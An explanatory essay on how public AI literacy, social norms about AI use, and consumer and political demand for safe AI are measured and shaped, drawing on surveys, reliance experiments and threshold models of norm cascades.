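# How public understanding, social norms and demand for safe AI form, drift and can be shaped

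## What public competence, norms and demand are and how they are measured

The safety of artificial intelligence (AI) depends mainly on the companies that build it and the governments that regulate it, but ordinary people affect it too. They use AI systems, judge each other's use of them, and choose between products and between politicians. Research on the public's role in AI safety covers public competence, the social norms around AI use, and the demand for safer AI, which people express both as buyers and as citizens.

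Public competence is the ability of ordinary people to judge when to rely on AI, notice its failures, and take an informed part in decisions about it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, then checks the answer with a pharmacist, is showing this competence. AI literacy is narrower and consists of knowing what AI is and does, and having the skill to use and judge it. Someone with a good deal of AI literacy can still act on a wrong answer because it is well written.

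A social norm is a rule people follow because they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they should. For example, norms determine whether an employee tells a colleague that AI wrote the first draft of a memo. Telling them can damage the employee's reputation. Duke University researchers found that people judge colleagues who use AI tools to be less competent and less motivated (reported in Shein, 2025, *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers*).

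Consumer demand for safety is the willingness to choose, pay for or switch to a product because it is safer. A user who leaves an app because its maker dismissed reports of harm adds slightly to this demand. Political demand for safety is public pressure on governments to make AI safer, through votes, contact with officials or protest. The simplest example is a voter who chooses a candidate because of the candidate's position on AI regulation.

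### Why AI safety might depend on the public

Users decide how much to delegate to AI, and a chatbot with a given error rate does much more damage when they act on its errors than when they catch them. Buyers influence whether caution is profitable. If a company delays a release for more testing and customers neither notice nor care, it loses money and a less careful rival gains. Voters can make safety rules easier or harder for a legislator to support. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research, argues that public attitudes will affect the direction of AI development and policy, and that some adaptations to AI risks will not work without public awareness and support.

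*We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*, by the British AI education advocates Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia, makes a stronger version of the argument. It holds that literacy gives people power as consumers, employees and users of public services. Its examples are the Home Office dropping a discriminatory algorithm and the British government reversing its decision to grade school-leaving exams by algorithm during the pandemic. Both cases show that pressure can work, but the essay does not show that the people who applied it had learned about AI beforehand. Students probably don't need AI education to object to a wrong exam grade.

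What any public can do is also limited, because much of what makes an AI system safe or unsafe happens before release, where no user or buyer can see it.

### The chain from information to incentives

The case for public influence depends on a causal chain. People get information about AI from their own use, the news or a classroom, and some of it becomes understanding. They also form beliefs about what others do with AI and what others approve of. These perceived norms and people's understanding together guide behaviour such as checking an answer, disclosing a draft, switching products or voting. Firms and legislators then change what they do if that behaviour harms or benefits them.

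Any of the four links can fail, and losses compound from one link to the next. If each link passed on half of a change (an illustration, not an estimate), a sixteenth of it would reach firms and legislators. A good quiz result after a lesson is therefore weak evidence that their incentives have changed.

On privacy, Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. More than 80 per cent were concerned about how companies use their conversations. Roughly 60 per cent did not know whether their assistant trained on those conversations, and 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou, who works for the company Profound, also counted how many of five protective tools each person used, such as temporary chats or deleting the history. Knowing the training policy was associated with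 using 0.34 more tools, and each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with using 0.17 more.

Zou concludes that knowledge, not concern, drives people to protect their privacy, but the data support a weaker claim. Scoring two points higher on concern is associated with the same increase in privacy tools used as knowing the policy, and people who already guard their privacy may be more likely to look up the policy. Still, the survey is fairly good evidence that people care about privacy but most lack the information they need to act on that concern.

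Separately, people can misjudge norms. In a survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments, *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) found that participants underestimated how positive others were about AI, and that this mistake lowered their own intention to adopt it. At the later stage of demand, a firm may see a cancelled subscription without learning why the customer left.

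### Measuring competence

The easiest way to measure AI literacy is to ask people to rate their own. A typical questionnaire asks how far they agree with statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". An objective test sets problems with right answers. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave both to 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan. One test item described four classroom tasks about a video game and asked which called for a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. Brainstorming new character designs did, but writing a step-by-step strategy did not. The teachers' self-ratings barely correlated with their test scores, as some overrated their knowledge and others underrated it.

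Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three other studies, with 2,765 German-speaking adults between them, and found a correlation of .055 between self-ratings and test scores, which means self-ratings account for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in test scores. The exact figure deserves little weight, because all three studies come from one research programme and the largest contains an unresolved statistical inconsistency. Scores on different tests correlate much more strongly. AICOS, the test that *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) introduced, correlated .58 with another knowledge test and .04 with self-ratings. Yet 13 of the 16 AI-literacy scales available in mid-2024 relied on self-report, which can fail to distinguish a course that raises people's confidence from one that teaches them something.

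Tests have their own blind spot, since knowledge is not conduct. For safety the more telling quantity is appropriate reliance: accepting an AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting right output is under-reliance, in the terms that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses. In a typical experiment a participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again. Researchers may count how often people switch to the AI's answer. With numerical answers they can compute the weight of advice:

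weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

Someone who guesses 100, reads that the AI estimates 200, and settles on 150 scores 0.5.

Both measures record how much people rely on AI, but not whether they should. Suppose two people each accept 80 of an AI's 100 answers, and 80 of the 100 are correct. Their reliance rates are identical even if one accepts exactly the 80 correct answers and the other accepts answers at random, ending up with an average of 64 correct and 16 wrong. For this reason, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains, researchers often measure reliance on good advice and on bad advice separately. The difference between the two reflects discernment, the ability to tell good output from bad.

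Self-ratings and questions about trust cannot replace this kind of observation. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skill did not predict how they managed a chatbot during a science task or how well they did on the task. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, while reliance is acting on that party's advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people took AI advice despite reservations about the system.

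### Measuring norms

To measure a norm, researchers need to know what people do, what they think others do, and what they think others approve of, all of which are hard to find out. Questionnaires like the one in *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) rely on students to report whether others approve of their AI use and whether they intend to hide it, but students who intend to hide it may not admit this.

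Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago for *Underreporting of AI use*. About 60 per cent said that they used AI, but respondents estimated on average that about 90 per cent of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*. The two figures should be close, because the respondents belong to the population they were describing. The researchers suspect that students underreport their own use out of shame, and respondents in a follow-up survey of 98 undergraduates associated admitting AI use with laziness or inability.

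According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, they also offer another explanation, that students may overestimate their peers' AI use because it is so visible on campus. Unlike the university, the outlet describes the 90 per cent as the share who believed that the average student uses AI. If that was the question, the figures may not conflict, since the average student is a user when 60 per cent use AI.

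A list experiment measures people's own conduct more accurately than direct questions do. Half the participants see a list of harmless statements and report only how many apply to them. The other half do the same with a list that also includes the sensitive statement. The difference between the two average counts estimates the share of people the sensitive statement applies to, without anyone having to admit to it. Nguyen and Goto used this method in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* and found that AI-assisted cheating among Vietnamese undergraduates was almost three times as common as direct questions suggested. That favours concealment as an explanation, at least for conduct that can get a student expelled.

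Pluralistic ignorance is a shared mistake about what most other people think or do. In the textbook case, Prentice and Miller (1993) found that Princeton students were less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed the average student was; *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises the surveys. A belief that everyone else drinks, or that everyone else uses AI for coursework, can lead people to join in, which makes the belief partly true. With AI, people may overestimate how much others use it and underestimate how much others like it. A survey that asks about only one of these beliefs will misdescribe the norm.

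### Measuring consumer demand

Stated preference is what people say they would choose, as opposed to revealed preference, which is what they choose when the choice has real consequences for them. Zou measured stated preference with a choice experiment. Each respondent chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans, with the option of choosing neither. The plans differed in price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained on them, and whether answers carried sponsored content. A statistical model estimates how strongly each feature and each extra dollar puts people off a plan. Dividing a feature's effect by the effect of an extra dollar gives the value of avoiding that feature in money. By this measure, avoiding human review was worth $11.20 a month and avoiding training was worth $2.97.

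Nobody paid these sums, and Zou warns against reading them as market prices. Studies disagree on how far to discount them. In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) combined 77 studies with both hypothetical and real payments, and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21 per cent on average. The overstatement was about ten percentage points larger in choice experiments than in direct questions about price. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 50 papers, put hypothetical payments at 3.2 times the real ones. Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at private goods. Safety that protects strangers as well as the buyer is partly a public good, so it may well need a correction larger than 21 per cent.

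Experimenters can also have people bid real money. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants received a sum of money and bid part of it to use an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 for success. A computer then drew a random price, and only participants who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. Because the bid doesn't set the price, participants gain nothing by bidding less than the tool is worth to them.

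Real behaviour can also mislead. A person who does not know that an assistant trains on conversations will not pay to prevent it, even if she would object if she knew. Chat history and saved preferences also make it harder to leave, so a customer may stay despite being dissatisfied.

### Measuring political demand

Opinion polls on AI mostly measure attitudes. Dreksler and colleagues report that, across the 189 public surveys in one database, 88 per cent of questions were about knowledge or beliefs, 4 per cent about emotions and 7 per cent about behaviour. They caution that people who support a use of AI may not use it themselves, and that people who do not support it may not act on that view politically.

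Attitude questions don't measure salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act. Attitudes and salience can differ widely. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cites a poll in which only 26 per cent of US voters viewed AI positively, but in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1 per cent named it the country's biggest issue. Legislators respond to what they believe voters care about, so polls of congressional staff, such as Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), are useful alongside polls of voters.

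Wording matters to both kinds of question. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia describe a British government survey that asked people to pick the greatest risks of AI from nine options. Environmental damage was not an option, so nobody could choose it. Open questions avoid this problem. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) used one to ask voters which issue they most wanted candidates to talk about. But open questions favour whatever is already in the news, and people may not think of a concern that they would recognise on a list.

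### Two claims: cultivation and drift

Cultivation is a deliberate effort to shape understanding, norms or demand through teaching, campaigns, rules, labels or public deliberation. Its advocates claim that it works. For that to be true, it has to change what people do, not only how they score on tests or how they feel. Advocates sometimes make this claim before the evidence supports it. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia call the benefits of AI literacy proven, but for civic participation they rely on studies of media education and assume that AI education would have the same effect.

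The other claim is that norms drift towards carelessness unless someone cultivates them. Norm drift is a gradual, unplanned change in what people consider acceptable. The usual explanation is the normalisation of deviance, in which people repeatedly break a safety rule without visible harm and come to see the breach as normal. For example, an employee stops checking her chatbot after it has been right fifty times, and a newcomer learns from her that nobody checks. Chief Learning Officer's *The rise of AI shadow culture* describes a workplace survey in which about 24 per cent of respondents said that careless habits, such as inadequate checking of AI content, had become normal where they worked, and 18 per cent admitted to such habits themselves. A survey taken at a single time cannot show drift, though, and the gap between the two figures has the same two explanations as the gap in Chicago.

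Finding out whether public attitudes to AI are drifting requires asking the same question over years. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) knew of no comprehensive long-running tracker of these attitudes in the United States. In a shorter series they cite, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, which does not fit a simple story of growing complacency. Those people may still have been checking their chatbots' answers less each month, but no attitude poll would have shown this.

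## How people form their picture of AI

Most people form their picture of AI from using it, from news, advertising and films, from people they know, and from what chatbots say about themselves. Each source leaves something out, and these gaps matter for safety because people rarely guard against a failure they have never thought of.

### Using AI

Regular users of a chatbot see answers that are wrong, wordy or off the point, and with time they may learn which requests produce them. But using it doesn't show them how the company collected its training data or how thoroughly it tested the system before release. It also exposes only the errors they can recognise. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar medicine may accept a plausible wrong answer and remember the exchange as a success.

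*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 American adults in August 2025 about a fictional chatbot. Its 24 scenarios, many adapted from reported incidents, covered twelve kinds of failure. About half the participants read only what the user was trying to do and described what might go wrong. The rest also read about a failure and judged how likely it was in real life.

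About 28 per cent of the answers about what might go wrong mentioned poor output, and 27 per cent mentioned invented facts. Very few mentioned companies misusing data, people with malicious aims, or systems that don't make their limits clear, although the researchers had written scenarios about all of these. Li and colleagues conclude that users notice the failures they experience directly. The results fit that conclusion, but most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, which probably made them less likely to think of malicious users.

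The sample was also unusually experienced with AI, since 93 per cent had used a generative AI tool. Non-users raised the misuse of data more often than users did, and one called the technology "built on the theft of intellectual properties". Non-users may avoid AI because of such objections, which would mean they learned about the problem without using the tools.

Good experiences with AI can also displace people's doubts about it. When survey participants explained their opinion of AI's capabilities, 55 per cent of the answers were entirely positive, and one person described AI as "non biased and fact based". Most non-users had negative opinions. A survey cannot show whether good experiences improve people's opinions of AI or whether people who already like AI are the ones who try it.

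People know more about the risks of AI than they volunteer when asked about it in general. When given a scenario about cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, participants thought of bodily injury whether or not they had read that the chatbot's recipe contained nuts. One person who used AI for recipes said they would not use it for this meal. But participants tended to rate physical harm as less likely than other harms.

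### News, advertising and fiction

News reports tell people about AI failures they would not experience themselves, such as a lawyer filing a document full of invented cases. Li and colleagues found that participants thought people misusing AI was more likely than technical faults. Everyone who read about students getting a chatbot to write their essays called it very likely, but only one person said the same of a chatbot summarising an article in gibberish. The researchers suggest that news coverage may explain this, because misuse is the most common kind of failure in reported incidents. However, they did not measure what news participants had seen, and some may have rated cheating as likely because they know students who cheat. They also had only about twenty people read each version of a scenario.

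Even accurate reporting gives little idea of how common a failure is, because it rarely includes how often the system worked and misses errors that nobody detected. It can still make people think about a new issue. In a survey by Li and colleagues, about 12 per cent of participants mentioned environmental damage when explaining their opinion of AI's impact. Earlier surveys had seldom found this concern, and the researchers suspect that media coverage prompted it. The survey predates the AI incidents of 2026, which may have changed what people mention.

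Advertising teaches people what a product can do, but advertisers have little reason to publicise how often it fails. *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, an article for marketers by Tully, Longoni and Appel, recommends campaigns that show AI producing lifelike images or providing "empathetic care", aimed at people who find these abilities extraordinary. It also warns that these customers may overestimate AI and overlook its limits, and recommends that advertisers be clear about what AI can and cannot do. These recommendations conflict if the appeal depends on customers not knowing how the product works.

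Fiction introduced the idea of machines with their own aims long before the public could use chatbots. Its machines tend to be powerful and purposeful, like the AI that rules humanity in *The Matrix*, and they teach audiences little about ordinary errors, such as a chatbot giving a bad recipe. These stories do not seem to dominate what people say about AI today. When Li and colleagues' participants raised negative effects, they most often mentioned job losses, environmental damage and the loss of creativity or critical thinking. People don't always mention everything they fear, so asking them directly about machines turning on humans might reveal more concern.

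### Other people and the chatbots themselves

Friends and colleagues can show someone what AI is useful for or pass on a warning after a bad experience. Like journalists, they are more likely to describe a triumph or a disaster than an ordinary exchange. They may also hide their own use, as the Chicago undergraduates appear to have done, so even a close friend's account can be incomplete.

People may also judge AI by the professionals who supervise it. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (Westerbeek, de León and van Weert, 2026) analysed answers from 3,915 members of a representative Dutch panel. People who were more confident that doctors could tell AI-generated content from human work were more likely to think that automated decisions would be helpful in healthcare. The standardised coefficient was .122, compared with .047 for people's ratings of their own AI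 literacy (0 would mean no association). Confidence in doctors is a sensible guide only if they can recognise AI content, which the survey did not test.

Chatbots can warn users about some of their limits, such as their tendency to make mistakes. But a chatbot generates descriptions of itself the same way it generates other answers, from its training and its developer's instructions, so they can be wrong. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, adapted from a reported incident, a veterinary chatbot answers a question about a dog's diarrhoea by declaring that the dog is at the end of its life, recommending euthanasia and listing nearby clinics. An owner who took the confident tone as a sign of competence could have the dog put down needlessly.

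People may see a chatbot that advertises many functions as capable without trusting it in other ways. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), an experiment on an assistant that helps with a Reddit post, therefore measures trust in the assistant's ability, benevolence and integrity separately. Some people also infer that chatbots have human qualities because chatbots use emotional language. This inference is central to a finding about who wants to use AI.

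### People who know less are often keener on AI

Most people expect those who understand AI to be the keenest to use it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel surveyed 301 people online. About 64 per cent expected knowledgeable people to want AI more, and 17 per cent expected them to want it less. All 36 executives the researchers surveyed at a large European insurer said they would aim new AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

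In seven studies from a 2025 paper, people with lower AI literacy were usually more receptive to AI, meaning more inclined to use it or to have it do a task in place of a human.

The first study compared 27 countries. It measured literacy with an index of AI talent that covers AI jobs, coursework and programming activity. It measured receptivity with a 2021 Ipsos opinion poll that asked, for instance, whether AI products make life easier and have more benefits than drawbacks. By the paper's estimates, agreement was about six percentage points lower in a country with twice the talent score of another, or just under four points lower after adjusting for life expectancy, schooling and income. This is weak evidence about individuals, because a country can employ many AI engineers while the rest of its population knows no more about AI than people elsewhere.

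The other six studies tested individuals with multiple-choice questions. For a 25-question test, the researchers used teaching materials and advice from data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. For a 17-question test, they had Claude and ChatGPT each write one question for every competency on an established list of 17, then chose the more suitable question from each pair. An adapted version in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* includes the question "Which of the following is NOT powered by AI?".

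The table gives the average change in receptivity for each additional correct answer.

| Study | Participants | Test | Measure of receptivity | Change per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | 25 questions | Willingness to use a chatbot for four written assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | 17 questions | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool (1–5) | −0.09 |
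| 4 | 1,006 American adults | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | 17 questions | Agreement with four general statements about AI (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1,006 consumers | 17 questions | Preference for AI over a human in ten tasks (1–7) | −0.12 for tasks that call for distinctly human traits, +0.08 for other tasks |

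In Study 4, a participant with ten more correct answers than another would score, on average, about one point lower on the seven-point scale. The difference is substantial, but individuals vary widely around these averages. In Study 3, literacy alone accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in reported use.

### Awe, magic and the kind of task

Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to awe. Suppose an AI system predicts which jokes people will find funny. People who do not know how it works may credit it with a sense of humour and be amazed, while those who know that it matches patterns in data are less likely to be impressed. In Study 4, participants with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and those who found AI more magical also tended to be more receptive to it. The same held for feelings of awe in Study 5.

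The researchers also tested more ordinary explanations, such as whether people with lower AI literacy are more receptive to AI because they overrate its abilities or worry less about its effects. In Study 5, lower scorers instead thought AI was less capable and feared it more, and in a follow-up to Study 6 they also considered its use less ethical. They were more receptive despite this worse opinion of AI. The article for marketers muddles this point by describing knowledgeable consumers as more focused on AI's limits and ethical problems.

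Awe is a plausible explanation, but probably only a partial one. In Study 4, perceptions of magic accounted for between 0.01 and 0.03 of the 0.10-point difference per correct answer. The study measured literacy, magic and receptivity in a single session, so it can't establish that a sense of magic came first and made people receptive.

Comparing tasks gives better support for the awe explanation. If awe is responsible, the link should weaken when a task doesn't seem to need a human mind. In Study 6, which covered 26 tasks, the link was weaker for those that participants considered objective or that depended less on distinctly human attributes.

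Study 7 randomly assigned participants to one of two sets of tasks from the same ten fields. In news reporting, one set included writing an opinionated editorial and the other checking facts and sources. People with lower literacy were more receptive to AI for tasks like the editorial, but less receptive for tasks like fact-checking. Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence for the explanation, although the study did not measure awe itself.

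### Reanalysis and contrary findings

In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed the public data from Study 3 and reproduced the overall link, then separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four kinds of tool, which generated images, organised work, designed websites or supported health. For these four, the predicted chance that someone had not used a given tool in the previous six months was 50 per cent at very low literacy and 82 per cent at very high literacy. For writing assistants, it was 27 per cent and 35 per cent, and the link was not statistically significant.

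With the original paper's control variables, however, lower literacy did predict more frequent use of writing assistants. The safest reading is that people who knew less about AI had tried more kinds of AI product. Whether they also used chatbots more depends on the statistical model.

Careless answers could produce a similar pattern. Someone clicking at random would do badly on the literacy test and also report using some of the four less common tools, each of which 65 to 78 per cent of participants had never used. But carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Study 3, the link remained after adjustment for scores on a general-knowledge test, which careless participants would also tend to fail. In Study 2, it remained significant after excluding the 42 per cent of students who failed an attention check.

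The reanalysis used the original participants' answers, so it cannot show whether the result holds in a new sample. Studies of other samples often find warmer attitudes among people with higher AI literacy. In *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students*, a study of 1,482 students, literacy correlated .285 with favourable attitudes and −.434 with anxiety. The anxiety result agrees with Tully and colleagues, who also found more fear among people who scored lower on literacy. The attitude result need not contradict their findings, since a person can think well of AI and still prefer a human for many tasks.

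Westerbeek and colleagues found no significant association between AI literacy and the belief that automated decisions in healthcare are risky. Familiarity with things like ChatGPT, deepfakes and algorithms was associated with seeing these decisions as more helpful and, more weakly, as riskier. People who used chatbots for health information saw less risk. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* notes that people can find AI both useful and worrying, so a single scale from hostile to favourable loses information.

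The Dutch null result is poor evidence that what people know about AI doesn't affect how risky they think it is. The study measured literacy with five self-ratings, such as whether people recognise when a website uses AI to tailor content to them, and self-ratings barely correlate with test scores. The statistical model also held familiarity constant. If knowledge affects perceived risk mainly by making people familiar with AI, this would hide some of the effect.

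*A double-edged impact of AI literacy on consumers' willingness* relies on self-ratings too, including the statement "I can evaluate the pros and cons of using artificial intelligence". Agreeing may reflect confidence more than knowledge, and confident people may well be more willing to use AI. This could explain much of the conflict with Tully and colleagues, but to find out, researchers would need to give the same people both kinds of measure and then observe their use of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, calls the evidence on literacy "nuanced" and finds a more consistent link between practical experience and favourable views.

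### Why the correlation does not show that teaching lowers use

Tully and colleagues measured how much people already knew about AI but did not teach them about it. They warn that efforts to demystify AI may reduce its appeal. According to Futurism's *Mirror World*, Appel told the *Wall Street Journal* that understanding AI as pattern-matching "can strip away the emotional experience". Their data are consistent with teaching reducing people's use of AI, but also with it having no effect or increasing use.

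In Study 3, people with high scores had more general knowledge, were more often men, and were more willing to adopt new technology. The researchers adjusted for these differences but could not adjust for everything. For example, people who enjoy writing might read more about AI and also prefer to write their own essays. Teaching other people the same facts would not make them enjoy writing. Causation could also run the other way, if a disappointing experience with a chatbot leads someone to find out how it works.

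Taking a course also differs from the years of reading, work and curiosity behind a high score. If the slope in Study 4 were causal, a course that taught people enough to answer three more questions correctly would lower their preference for AI by 0.3 points. But the same course might teach them to write better requests, which would make AI more useful to them. Tully and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for research on how literacy programmes affect receptivity to AI, which requires experiments in which some people receive the teaching and others do not.

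If Study 7 reflects a causal effect, teaching would make people less willing to give AI some tasks and more willing to give it others. Lower use would not necessarily be a failure, because the effect on safety would depend on how well AI performs each task and how carefully people check the results.

### The deficit model

The idea that knowledge brings acceptance has a long history in science communication, where critics call it the deficit model. It holds that people disagree with experts because they lack facts, and that giving them the facts will resolve the disagreement. *Latent profiles of college students' AI literacy* applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that people who poorly understand how AI works and what its risks are become uncertain and distrustful, and so resist it.

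Research on other sciences gives this model limited support. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found only a small positive correlation between scientific knowledge and favourable attitudes to science. In 2012 Dan Kahan and colleagues found that the Americans with the most scientific literacy and numeracy were the most divided along cultural lines over climate change, and that they were not the most worried about it.

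The public's distrust can also have good grounds. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster reached their land in 1986. Government scientists expected restrictions on selling sheep to last about three weeks, but on some farms they lasted for years. The scientists had relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, whereas in the peaty soils of the hills, the plants that sheep ate kept absorbing it. They had also disregarded what the farmers knew about their land and animals. Teaching the farmers more radiation science would not have restored their trust in the scientists.

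The Dutch healthcare survey fits this criticism, since people's opinions of AI were more closely associated with their confidence in doctors than with their literacy. Experts also disagree about how serious many of the risks of AI are, so anyone campaigning to bring the public into line with expert opinion would first have to decide which experts to follow.

Defenders of the model can reply that some facts can matter even when the average correlation is small. Michael Ranney and Dav Clark reported in 2016 that a short explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat increased people's acceptance of global warming. General quizzes may miss such effects because they test many facts that are irrelevant to the issue in dispute.

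This reply is somewhat persuasive for AI, since most people in Zou's survey did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Whether people mind such a practice once they learn of it will also depend on their values and how much they trust the company.

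## How social norms about using AI form and change

How people use AI also depends on what they think other people do and expect. An employee may know that chatbots make mistakes and still hand in unchecked work because everyone in the office seems to. Another may say nothing about using AI because she expects her colleagues to think less of her for it. Either employee could be wrong about what their colleagues do or think.

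### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave an influential account of social norms in "The Rules We Live By", the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her account, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know it and prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that others might reward them for complying or punish them for refusing, if only with gossip.

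These conditions distinguish norms from habits and conventions. People brush their teeth whether or not they expect others to, so brushing is a habit. Driving on the right is a convention, because drivers mostly want to do whatever other drivers do. Following a social norm usually means giving something up, such as a larger share of a cake or the credit for a well-written memo.

People's private opinion of a rule is a poor guide to whether they follow it. In Bicchieri's example, bribery is widespread in a society where it is illegal and many people condemn it. Similarly, a survey in which most employees favoured disclosing AI use would not show that they disclose it. By her definition, a norm can exist even when nobody follows it, if enough people would comply but do not believe that others will.

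### Disclosing AI help at work

A consulting firm might require analysts to tell readers when AI drafted part of a report. For this rule to be a norm, the analysts must first know it and agree on when it applies. Most would apply it to a chapter written by a chatbot, but fewer to corrected spelling. People can use such uncertainty to avoid a norm without openly breaking it. Bicchieri describes how the Ik, a group of hunter-gatherers, repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and expect a favour in return. An analyst who says she used AI only "for ideas" may similarly be avoiding the disclosure rule.

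The analysts also have a reason to break the rule. Suppose two of them are competing for a promotion, with outcomes scored as in one of Bicchieri's examples. If both disclose their AI use, each gets 3, because readers trust their reports and neither looks worse than the other. If both hide it, each gets 1. If only one discloses, she gets 0 and her rival gets 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each analyst does better by hiding whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but both do better if both disclose than if both hide.

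A norm changes what the analysts prefer. An analyst who accepts it likes mutual disclosure best and mutual concealment second best, so she wants to do whatever her rival does. The problem becomes one of coordination, with two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what she expects her rival to do. Each outcome tends to confirm the expectations behind it, which helps explain why, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes, norms can persist even when they are inefficient and widely unpopular.

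Analysts cannot easily tell how often others disclose their use of AI, because a report that does not mention AI looks the same whether its author avoided AI or hid it. Bicchieri suggests that norms about private behaviour may last longer because few people see the violations, and then collapse quickly once the violations become public. If the firm discovered that a chatbot had written half the reports presented as human work, analysts who had been disclosing might well stop.

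A manager who wants to establish the norm can work on each condition. Labelling her own AI-assisted drafts gives staff evidence that people disclose AI use, and asking about it in every review shows them that she expects disclosure. She can also make honesty less risky by not marking down reports that mention AI. An email announcing the policy does less, because it gives the analysts no reason to believe their rivals will comply.

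### Thresholds and cascades

People differ in how many others they wait for before following a new rule. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. A partner in the consulting firm might disclose her AI use when nobody else does, a threshold of 0. A trainee on probation might wait until 80 of 100 colleagues have disclosed theirs.

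In Granovetter's example, each person in a crowd of 100 will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. This number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. But if the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter, and the riot would end with one broken window.

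Let F(x) be the share of people with a threshold of x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined by step t. Then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when F(r) = r, meaning that everyone whose threshold has been met is already acting. In the original crowd, 1 per cent act unprompted, which meets the threshold of another 1 per cent, and the total keeps growing to 100 per cent. In the altered crowd, nobody beyond the first 1 per cent has a threshold of 1 per cent or lower, so the total stays at 1 per cent.

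The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Granovetter warns against inferring what individuals want from what a group does. If nobody in an office discloses AI use, most staff may object to disclosure, or they may all be waiting for someone to go first.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, find that the outcome depends less on one person if behaviour is slightly random. In their simulations, people became more likely to act as participation rose, and had a 50 per cent chance of acting when it reached their threshold. Even a little randomness removed most of the unpredictability in the outcome, because someone would occasionally act early and restart a stalled cascade. Randomness could also start a cascade in a group where nobody was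 willing to go first.

How a norm spreads also depends on whose behavior people can see. In Granovetter's model, rioters can all see each other, but employees mostly see their own team, so disclosing AI use could become normal in one department and never reach the next. Carelessness can also cascade, if people stop checking AI output once enough of their colleagues have stopped.

### How large a committed minority needs to be

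Estimates of how large a determined minority must be to change a group's norm have ranged from 10 per cent, in simulations of language, to about 40 per cent, in research on women in leadership. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 194 people recruited online, in ten groups of 20 to 30.

In each round, members of a group met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. They saw only their own and their partner's choices, yet every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added people who worked for them and kept using a different name.

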